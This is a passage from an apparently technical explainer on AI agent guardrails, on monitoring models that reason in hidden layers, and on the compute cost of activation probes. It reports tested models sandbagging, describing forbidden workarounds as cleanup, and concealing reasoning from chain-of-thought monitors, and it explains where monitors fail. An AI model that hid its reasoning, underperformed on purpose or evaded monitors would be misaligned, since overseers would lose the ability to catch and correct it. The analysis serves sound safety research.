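| GPT-5.6-Terra | +5.8 | −4.7 | −1.5 |

Blocking improved the safety score of all four agents on the digital tasks, but only one agent clearly benefited on the household tasks. Blocking also multiplied the number of tokens per task by 6.31 on the digital tasks and 3.15 on the household ones.

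Optional advice did little to improve safety. On the digital tasks, agents changed their next action after about 90 percent of consultations, but at most 20 percent of the recorded corrections turned an unsafe action into a safe one. On the household tasks, agents hardly ever asked for advice. An operator that wants predictions to protect users probably has to set up the system so that a prediction can stop an action.

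### Errors over fifty nodes

The guardrails above check a single line of actions, while a tree search has many more candidates. Suppose that it expands 50 nodes and that the checker's errors are independent. If all the nodes are safe and the checker has a false positive rate of 1 percent, the chance that it wrongly prunes at least one is

$$1-0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$$

If all 50 are unsafe and the checker misses 2 percent of unsafe nodes, the chance that at least one gets through is

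$$1-0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

Pruning a safe node by mistake tends to do less harm than missing an unsafe one. The search loses everything below the pruned node, but it can often find another safe plan without the user noticing. A missed unsafe node can become the plan that the agent carries out. An operator can therefore set a stricter threshold for pruning nodes than for blocking users, as long as the search still has branches left to explore.

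Chen and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 4.5 percent per action for SafePred on recorded WASP runs. At that rate, SafePred would have a 90 percent chance of wrongly pruning at least one of 50 safe nodes, and would wrongly prune two or three on average.

Real errors in a tree are unlikely to be independent, because many branches share their first steps. A checker that misclassifies the snapshots folder as a cache may pass every plan that deletes it. The 64 percent is therefore an overestimate for a group of similar plans, but running the same checker on fifty branches may give little more protection than running it on one if the mistake is in the steps they share.

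DreamGuard allows for repeated checks in the same way as Gao's alarms, by taking the highest risk score in each safe calibration run. It then sorts these maxima and uses the k-th lowest as its threshold:

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where n is the number of safe runs and α is the share of safe runs in which the operator will accept an alarm. A score that equals the threshold also sets off an alarm. With 99 runs and α = 0.05, k is 95, so the five calibration runs with the highest maxima would do so, assuming no ties. An operator could apply the same method to a tree, using the highest score among all the nodes in each safe search.

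This threshold did not carry over well to other tasks. DreamGuard raised false alarms in 3.7 percent of safe runs on new SafetyDrift data, but in 29.4 percent of safe runs on AgentDojo, the planted-instruction benchmark that Gao used for activation probes.

### Why the search finds the checker's mistakes

Even a low miss rate can be a problem when a search chooses among the plans that pass the checker. Suppose the program has 40 safe complete plans and 10 unsafe ones, and every unsafe plan frees more space than any safe one. The checker passes every safe plan and misses 2 percent of unsafe ones.

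On average, 0.2 unsafe plans pass along with the 40 safe ones. If the program picked at random from the plans that passed, the chance of an unsafe choice would be about 0.5 percent. But the program picks the plan with the highest score, so an unsafe plan wins whenever at least one gets through. With independent errors, the chance of that is

$$1-0.98^{10} \approx 0.18$$

With the same checker in both cases, choosing by score makes a bad outcome more than 30 times as likely, because the unsafe plans score well. In the disk example, they would score well because deleting the largest folder frees the most space.

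A similar problem affects the value estimate. If 50 plans were all truly worth 0.5 and their estimates had random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate would average about 0.72, even though that plan is no better than the others. If the estimate includes a safety term, plans with overestimated safety are the most likely to be chosen. More search makes this worse unless the estimates also improve.

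Running a second, different checker on the winning plan can help a lot. If it also missed 2 percent of unsafe plans, independently of the first, the chance that any of the ten passed both would be only 0.4 percent. But the operator has to keep the second checker's scores out of the search, or the search will favour unsafe plans that both checkers miss. A program that keeps submitting revised plans until one passes creates a milder version of the same problem.

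### When the predicted outcome is wrong

A prediction can be true and still leave out what the decision depends on. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (Hu, Cristea and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that installs a software update from an unverified source. A world model may correctly predict that the installation will succeed but omit the source. The sentence about 400 GB of free space has the same defect.

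People who reviewed 3,000 predictions from ten open models judged 86.1 percent of them plausible. Plausibility was a weak indicator of whether a model correctly decided to execute an action, ask the user or block it. One model wrongly allowed only 0.08 percent of unsafe actions and blocked nearly everything it should have blocked, but it never chose "ask" in the cases that called for it.

The checker should ask the user about the snapshots folder. Blocking every uncertain action would save the backups, but it would also stop a user who wanted to delete them. Asking is awkward during tree search, because the user could get 50 questions about plans that may never run. A program could instead mark the uncertain branches, let the search continue and ask only if the search selects a marked branch.

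Longer rollouts add further errors. If each predicted step had an independent 90 percent chance of being right, all five steps of a rollout would be right only 59 percent of the time. Zhao and colleagues tested predictions against recorded runs and found that several models missed many more risks beyond the first step, even when their overall accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy stayed high because most actions were safe, so "no risk" was usually the correct answer. Not every model declined steadily, and some recovered at later steps.

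They also altered the predictions to see which parts the agent used. When they replaced the explanation with unrelated text but kept the risk judgment, Qwen3.5-27B's safety score rose by 3.5 points and its task completion fell by 10.5 points. The judgment seems to have provided most of the protection, while the explanation helped the agent find another way to complete the task.

Reversing every prediction produced the experiment's highest safety score, 90.1, but task completion fell to 13.7. The guardrail was blocking actions it had predicted were safe, and an agent that completes few tasks has little opportunity to break a rule. A predictive guardrail's safety score therefore means little without its task completion score.

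Better predictions of single steps may not be enough to prevent violations either. The researchers replaced the world model with a sandbox, which ran each action on a copy of the environment and checked the actual result. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as the 85.1 with the world model's predictions. Violations still happened later in the task, when the agent took steps that the earlier test hadn't covered.

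A wrong prediction can also make an agent less careful. In one recorded case, an agent prepared a document for publication, received a forecast of zero risk and published it without further checks. It might have made the same mistake without the forecast, but the forecast gave it a reason to stop checking.

### How much tree search is there in deployed products?

Public evidence of tree search in general-purpose chatbots and agents is scarce. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the best-known developer report, a January 2025 paper on its reasoning model R1, which lists Monte Carlo tree search among the company's unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek had divided answers into smaller parts and searched over them with the help of a value model, hoping to improve the language model by training it on the results.

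DeepSeek gave two main reasons for the failure. First, text has far more possible continuations than a chess position has moves, and when the company limited how far each node could expand, the search could settle on a mediocre answer. Second, a value model guided every step of the search, and a good one was hard to train. DeepSeek still thought MCTS could improve answers when paired with a value model trained beforehand, but it could not get the model to improve repeatedly through its own searches. The report is nearly two years old and describes one company's attempt, so it doesn't show that others have failed.

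Another obstacle for products is that MCTS can use many tokens before it completes a single answer. Mahila and colleagues gave an MCTS method 3,000 tokens for each problem in Math500, a collection of harder maths problems. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it produced no complete answer to 74 percent of them. With 10,000 tokens, it still failed on 31 percent. These are small models, and a company could allow more tokens in its most expensive service, but a chatbot that often ran out of tokens before answering would be hard to sell.

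Parallel sampling is better documented. Google says that Gemini 3 Deep Think explores several hypotheses at once, as Doshi's announcement described. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 mentions a "pro" setting that uses parallel computing when answering. If the attempts run independently and a program then chooses among them, the process is a one-level tree. The operator could check each attempt before the program chooses, and the arithmetic for 50 plans would apply with the actual number of attempts in place of 50.

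Neither description specifies the number of attempts, the rule for choosing between them, or whether the system drops or splits an attempt partway through, so an outsider can't tell whether a product uses parallel samples, tree search or a mixture of the two. Both also leave out whether safety monitors read the rejected attempts.

Some companies may use tree search only during training. A user's request then starts no search, so there are no branches to prune. The company could still check the branches while producing the training data, when a delay of several seconds wouldn't keep any user waiting.

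## What changes when models reason in hidden layers instead of text?

When a model does more of its reasoning in hidden layers, checks on its activations become more necessary but harder to verify. Developers use the written chain of thought to label examples of misbehaviour and to confirm alarms, so they lose evidence as the text reveals less of the reasoning. This is already happening with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which can solve much harder problems than its predecessor without writing anything first, and whose chain of thought gives a monitor less information. It is unclear how much the model's design contributes to this.

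### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Because each layer can use only what lower layers have computed, an ordinary model with L layers can carry out at most L dependent steps in a forward pass, if one layer counts as one step. A longer prompt doesn't raise the limit, because extra tokens let the model do more work side by side without adding any layers. Each written token allows one more trip through the layers. After k written tokens, the longest possible chain has (k + 1)L steps, so a calculation with N dependent steps requires

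$$k \ge \left\lceil \frac{N}{L}\right\rceil - 1$$

For 1,000 steps and 100 layers, the model must write at least nine tokens before it can give the answer.

Each token chosen from a vocabulary of 200,000 also conveys at most log₂ 200,000, or about 17.6 bits, so nine tokens carry fewer than 160 bits from the network's last layer back to its first. A model has to write many more than nine tokens to keep track of a complicated intermediate result.

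Monitoring also requires that people can understand what the model writes. Korbak and colleagues argue that they can by default, because models learn from human writing and tend to use the chain of thought much as people use language. They call the combination of the two claims the externalized reasoning property. The layers guarantee only that some information passes through the text. The text is readable because of how the model was trained, and further training could change that.

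OpenAI tested the argument on Astra in an experiment described in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The model had to solve a maths problem secretly while working on a programming task. OpenAI picked problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, so that it would need to reason in text. A monitor that read the whole session detected the extra problem every time. This is what the argument predicts, although the monitor was set up to look for irrelevant maths, which made detection easier.

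### What the text can leave out

The depth limit restricts how much a model can do without writing, but it doesn't ensure that the model writes down the incriminating part of its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues point out that even on a hard task, the text might contain only the harmless-looking steps. They also consider it an open question whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, though they think many do, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection. Deleting the snapshots folder in the disk example doesn't require difficult reasoning.

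Text can also misstate the reasoning. In an OpenAI test with health questions, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of the change. In another test, with coding tasks that had no legitimate solution, Astra often described a forbidden workaround as ordinary code cleanup. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was more likely to write that it was bypassing a restriction. This misleads a monitor that reads the text, though OpenAI doesn't take it as proof of deliberate concealment.

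Models are getting better at reasoning without text. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra competition maths problems, made it answer immediately, and estimated its time horizon, which is how long the problems take a person when the model solves half of them. The estimate was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its estimate. But OpenAI also found a large increase in its own tests, including tasks where the model had to give a number immediately and had nowhere else to write its working.

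A single forward pass can do work that would take a person half an hour, because the pass limits the number of dependent steps, not total computation. A model can recall a result that a person would have to derive, and it can try many things in parallel. OpenAI has no plans to let customers switch Astra's reasoning off, but a model that can do this much in one pass can write very little even when its reasoning is on.

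### Running the same layers several times

Recurrent depth, which runs one block of layers several times on each token, raises the limit directly. Engineers also call models with this design looped transformers. If F stands for the whole block and $s_r$ for the vector after pass r, then

$$s_r = F(s_{r-1}), \qquad r = 1, \dots, R$$

Ordinary layers below the block supply $s_0$, and ordinary layers above it turn $s_R$ into a prediction. Suppose a model has 60 ordinary layers and a block of 40 layers that runs eight times. Each token then goes through

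$$60 + 8 \times 40 = 380$$

layers in sequence, although the model stores the weights of only 100. The calculation with 1,000 steps could now get by with two written tokens instead of nine. Results from the top of the block return to its bottom seven times before the model writes anything.

In the disk example, an agent might represent on an early pass that the snapshots folder is the largest, on a later pass that it holds the only backups, and on a still later pass that the user would object to losing them. Looping allows for this, but nobody has shown a general language model doing it.

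Looping in current products follows research models from 2024 and 2025. Coconut, a 2024 method by Hao and colleagues, leaves out the written token altogether. As *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) explains, it feeds the model's hidden state directly back in as the next input embedding. In the notation used so far, where $x_{t+1}$ is the next input and E looks up a token's embedding,

$$\text{ordinary: } x_{t+1} = E(\text{token}_t) \qquad\qquad \text{Coconut: } x_{t+1} = h_{L,t}$$

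Each of these hidden steps adds as many layers of computation as a written token would, but produces no text for a monitor to read. It can also carry far more information. A vector of 8,000 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 128,000 bits, compared with 17.6 for a token, though a model would probably use only a small part of that capacity.

In 2025, Geiping and colleagues trained a 3.5-billion-parameter model with recurrent depth. Its operator can increase the number of loops after training, according to *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026). The same paper cites evidence that a shallow looped model nearly matches an ordinary model of the same total depth on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* notes that small models that refine their answers in loops have also learned to solve Sudoku and plan routes through mazes.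 These models are specialised, but they show that a network can solve planning problems by looping, without writing out its steps.

### What OpenAI has confirmed about Astra's design

In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues accused the publication of causing undue alarm and said that OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn*). Their response in effect confirmed that Astra loops to some extent. Pachocki promised more details later, so outsiders did not yet have the two numbers they needed for the formula above, the size of the block and the number of passes.

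A looped model can also write out its reasoning. Astra's system card reproduces several of its chains of thought, so Astra doesn't fit Kahn's general description of looped models as producing no text except the final answer.

Critics were still worried. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed out that investigators had relied on the models' chains of thought to work out what happened in the Hugging Face attack. Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which named Coconut and Geiping's model as examples of designs that could remove this kind of evidence.

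Several of the experts in Kahn's report were more concerned about the precedent Astra sets than about Astra itself. Looping can reduce computing costs, and competitors who copy the design might loop much more. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with technical specifications. An obvious one would be a cap on the number of sequential layers per token, which would be easy to state and, for someone with access to the model, easy to verify. But a cap would not stop a model from learning to do more reasoning in the same number of layers.

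Pachocki expects chain-of-thought monitoring to get harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture. OpenAI's evidence for this is about controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about the content or style of its chain of thought. High controllability is worrying because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to hide things in it. For chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9 percent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 percent and GPT-5.5 1.7 percent. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes didn't cause the difference.

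Astra's controllability rose particularly during reinforcement learning. In an earlier study, covered in March 2026 by The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, this kind of training instead reduced controllability by a factor of more than ten. OpenAI is still investigating the cause of Astra's increase. It has found that controllability increases along with the ability to work without any chain of thought. Its statement about architecture doesn't cover that ability, so looping could have contributed to it. To find out, OpenAI would have to train matching models with and without loops and compare what each can do without a chain of thought.

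### How much harder Astra is to monitor

OpenAI measures monitorability by having a model perform a task while a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what it did. For Astra, the monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol. It saw only the chain of thought, only the actions, or the whole session. The score combines the share of positive cases that the monitor catches with the share of negative cases that it clears:

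$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

A monitor that catches 80 percent and correctly clears 90 percent scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0.

When the monitor saw only the chain of thought, its score was lower for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap came from short or nearly empty chains of thought that omitted the evidence, and it narrowed when Astra wrote more. The score was also lower for Astra when the monitor saw the whole session, but higher when it saw only the actions. Part of that improvement is not reassuring, because in one test Astra was clumsier than GPT-5.6 Sol at covering up the same violation.

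The largest differences appeared when OpenAI instructed the models to avoid detection. One experiment tested sandbagging by having the models deliberately answer questions about dangerous subjects incorrectly. A monitor that read the chain of thought caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11 percent of Astra's. In a sabotage experiment, a sensitive monitor with access to the whole session missed almost nothing. Sabotage involves visible actions, but a deliberate mistake looks just like an honest one. A check on activations could therefore help a lot with detecting sandbagging, if someone can build one that works.

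*OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that Astra is more likely to intentionally conceal its reasoning. OpenAI's evidence is narrower and comes mostly from tests in which the model was told to hide something, although in some cases Astra revealed less as soon as it learned a monitor was present.

OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation based on 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. But a monitor assigned those flags, so the decline in monitorability may explain part of the difference. As a hypothetical example, if the monitor had caught 80 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's serious cases and only 40 percent of Astra's, the true totals would be close, at about 91 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85 for Astra. The real effect is probably smaller, because serious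 misbehaviour in coding tasks, such as deleting data from cloud storage, tends to be visible in the model's actions.

### What happened after Astra

*Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 UK AI Security Institute paper by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight of AI systems was likely to erode without intervention. Jordan Taylor, the first author, was more reassuring about the present in a personal post. He wrote that monitors can usually catch models that deliberately do bad things, and that white-box tools can usually find hidden goals, at least when the model is aware of having them. He added that conditions may become harder in the future.

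By December, the institute had more data from testing models before their release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

The institute's tests found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than earlier models. Its reasoning is still generally understandable, but more of its phrases have no clear meaning, and there is preliminary evidence that it becomes less legible in the later turns of a long task. Reasoning summaries, which outside users see in place of the raw text, were missing for up to 80 percent of some long cybersecurity sessions. The institute did not test whether Astra can evade monitors.

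The trend continued with OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that it is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. He adds that monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

Models also have a commercial reason to write less, because customers pay for each token. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work while using 22 percent fewer output tokens. Output can include finished documents as well as reasoning, so the figure doesn't show how much of the reduction came from reasoning. But a developer that rewards short output will probably have less text to monitor, whatever the model's architecture.

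In Astra's system card, OpenAI promised not to accept a further decline beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned. It gave no figure for the limit. It lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating.

### What activation checks gain and lose

A probe can still read a model's activations when the chain of thought is empty. Looping gives it more opportunities to do so, because the serving software could run the probe on a token's vector after each pass and stop the model before it writes anything.

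The extra passes also complicate the design of a probe. In the example with 380 layers, each looped layer produces eight activations per token, and the developer must choose which to use. The activation after the second pass may represent a half-finished calculation, so probe weights trained on the eighth pass may not fit it. If the operator later increases the number of passes, the old threshold may no longer be right, as can also happen after a model update. A probe that reads every layer, like Anthropic's, would process 380 activations per token instead of 100.

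Developers can solve those problems by measuring more, but for that they need correctly labelled sessions. When the right label depends on what the agent knew or intended, the chain of thought is often the best evidence.

Suppose an agent deletes something it knows the user needs in 100 of 10,000 sessions, but its chain of thought reveals that knowledge in only 40 of them. A developer who labels sessions by reading the chain of thought will mark the other 60 as innocent mistakes. The table compares two hypothetical probes using those labels.

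| What the probe responds to | Cases it really catches | Cases it appears to catch | Apparent false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The knowledge itself, written or not | 100 of 100 | 40 of 40 | 60 |
| Only knowledge that the model also writes down | 40 of 100 | 40 of 40 | 0 |

The second probe appears perfect but adds nothing to a text monitor, which would catch the same 40 cases. The first probe is actually perfect, but the 60 cases missing from the text are counted as its errors. Its false positive rate therefore appears to be 0.6 percent, which might lead the developer to reject it or raise its threshold. The apparent rate would have been only 0.1 percent if the text had revealed 90 of the 100 cases, so these labels become more misleading as a model writes less.

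In OpenAI's layered monitoring of deployed models, a language model reads the session and reviews alarms from the activation probes. If a probe correctly detects something the agent never wrote down, the reviewer may find no support for the alarm in the session and dismiss it.

Tools that put activations into words have the same problem, because researchers also use written reasoning to check them. In the blackmail scenario, Claude wrote down its suspicions of being tested, which is how Anthropic's researchers discovered that their verbalizer had missed them. They would have had no way to notice the miss with a model that didn't write out its reasoning.

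Researchers can get labels from other sources, such as artificial tasks. *Inside the Loop* (2026) examines looped transformers on permutation traversal, a task in which each item points to the next, so the correct intermediate steps are known in advance. Those steps are rarely known in advance for the tasks real agents perform.

Developers could also train models so that their hidden steps can be decoded into text. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* describes methods, including its own, in which hidden states decode into the correct written steps. A monitor could then read the decoded steps almost as it reads a chain of thought. But the training needs examples of correct written reasoning, and the model doesn't necessarily rely on a state that decodes into a step. Llama-3.1-70B, for instance, encoded a coming rhyme at the newline but hardly used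 it there. To test whether the model relies on the decoded states, developers would have to edit them and check that the answers change accordingly.

Developers can also tell a model to misbehave. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on the questions about dangerous subjects, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent, and OpenAI knew which runs were deliberate without reading any reasoning. A probe trained on those runs might only detect the instruction to underperform, which the activations will also represent. A better test would be to suppress the pattern the probe responds to and see whether accuracy returns to 84.8 percent. If it did, that would be good evidence that the pattern causes the underperformance. This test requires no chain of thought, but developers need to know how accurate the model is when it is not underperforming. They know this for a test they have run before, but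 usually not for a new task.

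## What do the checks cost in computing, memory and delay?

Probes need so little arithmetic that a service can run them on every token. A separate classifier can increase computing by up to about 25 percent, and explaining activations in words can take many times more computing than writing the answer. However, sending the activations to a probe can take far longer than scoring them, and a badly designed connection can make users wait ten times as long for an answer to begin.

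### Counting operations

A linear probe performs two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. A separate classifier does the same with nearly all of its parameters for every token. If the probe reads all L layers of a model whose activations have d entries, and the classifier has N parameters, the costs per token are

$$C_{\text{probe}} \approx 2Ld, \qquad C_{\text{classifier}} \approx 2N$$

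The second formula leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, so it underestimates the classifier's cost on long texts.

In the *Constitutional Classifiers++* paper, Cunningham and colleagues apply these formulas to Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They give it 46 layers and a width (the d in the formula) of 4,096, which comes to about 377,000 operations. Those dimensions are wrong. The model's configuration file, as quoted on Hugging Face, lists 62 layers and a width of 5,376. The figure of 46 layers belongs to the older Gemma 2 27B, according to the list of models in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025). The correct result is

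$$2 \times 62 \times 5{,}376 = 666{,}624$$

The classifier is the smaller Gemma 3 4B. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 3.2 billion parameters for it, excluding its embeddings and image encoder, so it needs about 6.4 billion operations per token, nearly 10,000 times as many as the probe. With the wrong dimensions, the ratio would be about 17,000, so the mistake overstates the probe's advantage by a factor of about 1.8 but doesn't affect the conclusion.

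Gemma 3 27B itself needs about 51.2 billion operations per token. The probe would add 0.0013 percent to that, and the classifier 12.5 percent.

### The cost of a cascade

In a cascade, the second check runs only on the share f of traffic that the first one escalates:

$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2$$

With the Gemma figures and an escalation rate of 5 percent, close to the rate in Anthropic's production system, the cost per token is

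$$0.67\text{ million} + 0.05 \times 6{,}418\text{ million} \approx 322\text{ million}$$

This is about 0.63 percent of what the guarded model needs. The probe accounts for 1/500 of that, so an operator who wants to save more has to escalate to the second classifier less often or use a smaller one.

When the first check is itself a language model, however, it can account for most of the compute. In Anthropic's cascade without a probe, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10 percent of traffic. The cascade therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the second classifier on all traffic. The first classifier accounted for 77 percent of that total, matching the share Cunningham and colleagues report. Most of the saving from a probe therefore comes from replacing the check that runs on all traffic.

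In this formula, f must be the share of tokens escalated, not the share of conversations. If escalated conversations were three times as long as average, escalating 5 percent of conversations would send 15 percent of all tokens to the second classifier. The checks would then need nearly three times as much computation as the formula gives for f = 0.05.

### Anthropic's comparison of cheap monitors

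A check with low overhead is only useful if it catches enough harmful prompts. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) compared monitors on both overhead and detection. The researchers trained the monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about making biological weapons. The test prompts included 2,500 that human testers had used to get harmful answers. The monitors read only the prompt, not the answer.

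For comparison, the researchers used separate classifiers of four sizes, which needed roughly 0.6, 2, 9 and 25 percent as much computing as the model they protected. The largest is a realistic benchmark, since using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a classifier for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25 percent to the cost of running Sonnet.

A probe with a moving average did better than the 2 percent classifier but worse than the 9 percent one. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than even the smallest classifier. The researchers also retrained a copy of the protected model's last layer as a classifier, which could reuse the lower layers' computations. This retrained layer slightly outperformed the 25 percent classifier. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers was not clearly better than retraining one.

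The paper estimates a computing overhead of 4.25 percent for the retrained layer and 0.1 percent for the moving-average probe. Both figures are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the model's dimensions confidential. The 0.1 percent is probably an overestimate, because reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B would add only about an eightieth of that.

Using either method as the first stage of a cascade also cut the largest classifier's compute by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss in performance. With a compute budget below 5 percent, the probe was the best first stage.

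None of the attacks in the test targeted these monitors, and the testers didn't know the monitors were there. This is a serious gap for a cascade, because an attacker who can reliably fool the weak first check never triggers the strong second one. The study shows that monitors that use little compute can match ones that use a lot on a fixed set of attacks, which is a lower standard than withstanding people who are trying to fool them.

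### Getting the activations to the check

Software for serving language models is built for speed and may not provide access to their activations. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) says that vLLM, a popular open-source serving program, doesn't support access to important internal states, and presents a plug-in that provides it.

*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version of the plug-in by having it copy every layer's activations into main memory. Even at one request per second, the wait for the first token rose from 12–34 milliseconds to 152–252 milliseconds, and each later token took five to eight times as long as normal. The plug-in made the model wait for each copy to finish and stopped the graphics chip from replaying a prepared sequence of operations, one of the main ways serving software saves time.

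Yu and colleagues built an alternative that copies activations to a reserved area of the chip's own memory, then uses a separate process to move them out while the model continues running. This added 0.4 to 6.8 percent to the time for offline batches and about 6 percent on average under moderate live load.

The connection between the chip and main memory still limits speed. Reading prompts took the model about seven to eight times as long when the researchers recorded from 325 points in the network. Skipping the recordings for some requests reduced the added time from 692 to 56 percent. An operator could accept these gaps in a research project, but a safety monitor that skips requests when traffic is heavy gives attackers an obvious opportunity.

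A probe can avoid nearly all of this copying if it runs on the same chip as the model. In a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, the activations for one token occupy 1.3 megabytes, while a probe's score occupies four bytes. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from a team at the Chinese company Ant Group, describes probes built this way into two serving programs. With 1 to 32 requests running at once, the probe added less than 0.5 percent to the time per token. When it also scored the prompt, it added roughly 1 to 2 percent to the wait for the first token, though some of those measurements were very noisy. The team was testing its own product, but it has published the code, so others can repeat the measurements.

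Gao measured the delay and memory use from capturing activations at one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, but not from running the probe or acting on its score. Capturing activations added no measurable delay to a single request, which took about 26 milliseconds per forward pass, and added 0.067 percent to the time for a batch of eight. The captured activations took up 4 to 41 megabytes, depending on the length of the text.

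*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that reading the activations at the end of the prompt and scoring them with a probe took 0.38 milliseconds in total for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 0.69 milliseconds for Llama-3.3-70B. The larger probe had 11 times as many weights but took less than twice as long, so most of the time seems to be fixed overhead from starting the operation and fetching the data. This delay is no problem once per request. If the same code ran after every token, and each token took 5 milliseconds, even 0.38 milliseconds would add nearly 8 percent to the generation time.

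### Batching and models split across chips

A server batches requests so that it can fetch the model's weights from memory once for the whole batch. Anything else that uses the chip's memory can shrink the batch. On an 80-gigabyte chip, Yu and colleagues could run 124 Qwen3-14B requests at once, or 116 with their recording tool switched on. In another test, a standard library's built-in method of returning activations ran out of memory with 64 requests.

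A separate classifier needs memory for its own weights. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) compares several ways of guarding a 3-billion-parameter model. Peak memory was 6.5 to 7.0 gigabytes with a probe and 22.8 gigabytes with Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter classifier. The difference of about 16 gigabytes matches the size of Llama Guard 3's weights at two bytes per parameter. This extra memory would matter much less if the guarded model were very large or if many servers shared one classifier.

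Large models are often split across several chips. If each chip g holds part of an activation, it can compute its own part of the probe's score:

$$w\cdot h = \sum_g w^{(g)}\cdot h^{(g)}$$

The chips then exchange only one number each, but they have to do it before the next token if the probe is to stop the answer in time. If the layers are divided among the chips instead, a probe that reads every layer has to wait for the last chip. Yu and colleagues avoided this coordination by having each chip record its own part, leaving the parts to be joined later. On one, two and four chips, recording added between 1.7 and 3.3 percent overhead. That is encouraging for logging, but the test didn't include a decision that all the chips had to wait for.

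### Waiting for a verdict

A probe can score an answer while the model writes it. A separate classifier lags by at least one forward pass of its own, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out. In a cascade, only escalated cases wait for the second check, so the average delay is misleading. If the second check takes half a second and 5 percent of requests need it, the average delay is 25 milliseconds, but each of those requests waits half a second.

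For ordinary text, a service can show the answer as it appears and cut it off if the second check fails, but it can't do that with a command that deletes files. At the same escalation rate, an agent that issued 100 commands would lose about two and a half seconds in total. In the disk example, that short delay is worth accepting if it saves the backups.

Human review can cost more than all the computing. In the earlier example, a million requests produced 509 alarms after one check and about 13 after two. Assuming a person took five minutes to review each alarm, that would mean about 42 hours of work with one check and about one hour with two. Gao says his experiments left out the costs of human review and of wrongly blocked actions. For an operator, the reduction in review work may be the best reason to add a second classifier.

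### Keeping activations for later

An investigator might want a complete record of what a model was computing before an incident. For Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, the record at two bytes per number would take up

$$8{,}192 \times 2 = 16{,}384\text{ bytes}$$

per token and layer, or about 16 kilobytes. All 80 layers over a million tokens would fill about 1.3 terabytes. The text itself, stored as four-byte token numbers, would take up 4 megabytes.

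*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) stored about 3 terabytes of data, most of it activations. Generating the text and extracting the activations took several weeks to months, and saving the activations slowed generation substantially. By contrast, writing to disk added only 4.9 percent to the running time in one of Yu and colleagues' tests, but a busy service would soon run out of disk space.

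Storing one layer instead of 80 would reduce the space needed for the million tokens to 16 gigabytes, and storing only a probe's scores would reduce it to 4 megabytes. The operator could also keep only the text and rerun the model on it after an incident. This takes a full forward pass, but only for the few sessions that anyone looks at, so it is probably the sensible default. The operator would also have to keep the exact version of the model.

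### From probes to explanations and search

The Jacobian lens, which lists the words an activation makes the model more likely to say, takes more computation than a probe because it scores the whole vocabulary. At one layer of Gemma 3 27B, multiplying by the lens's matrix would take about 58 million operations, and scoring every word would take about 2.8 billion. An operator watching for only a few words could skip nearly all of the scoring.

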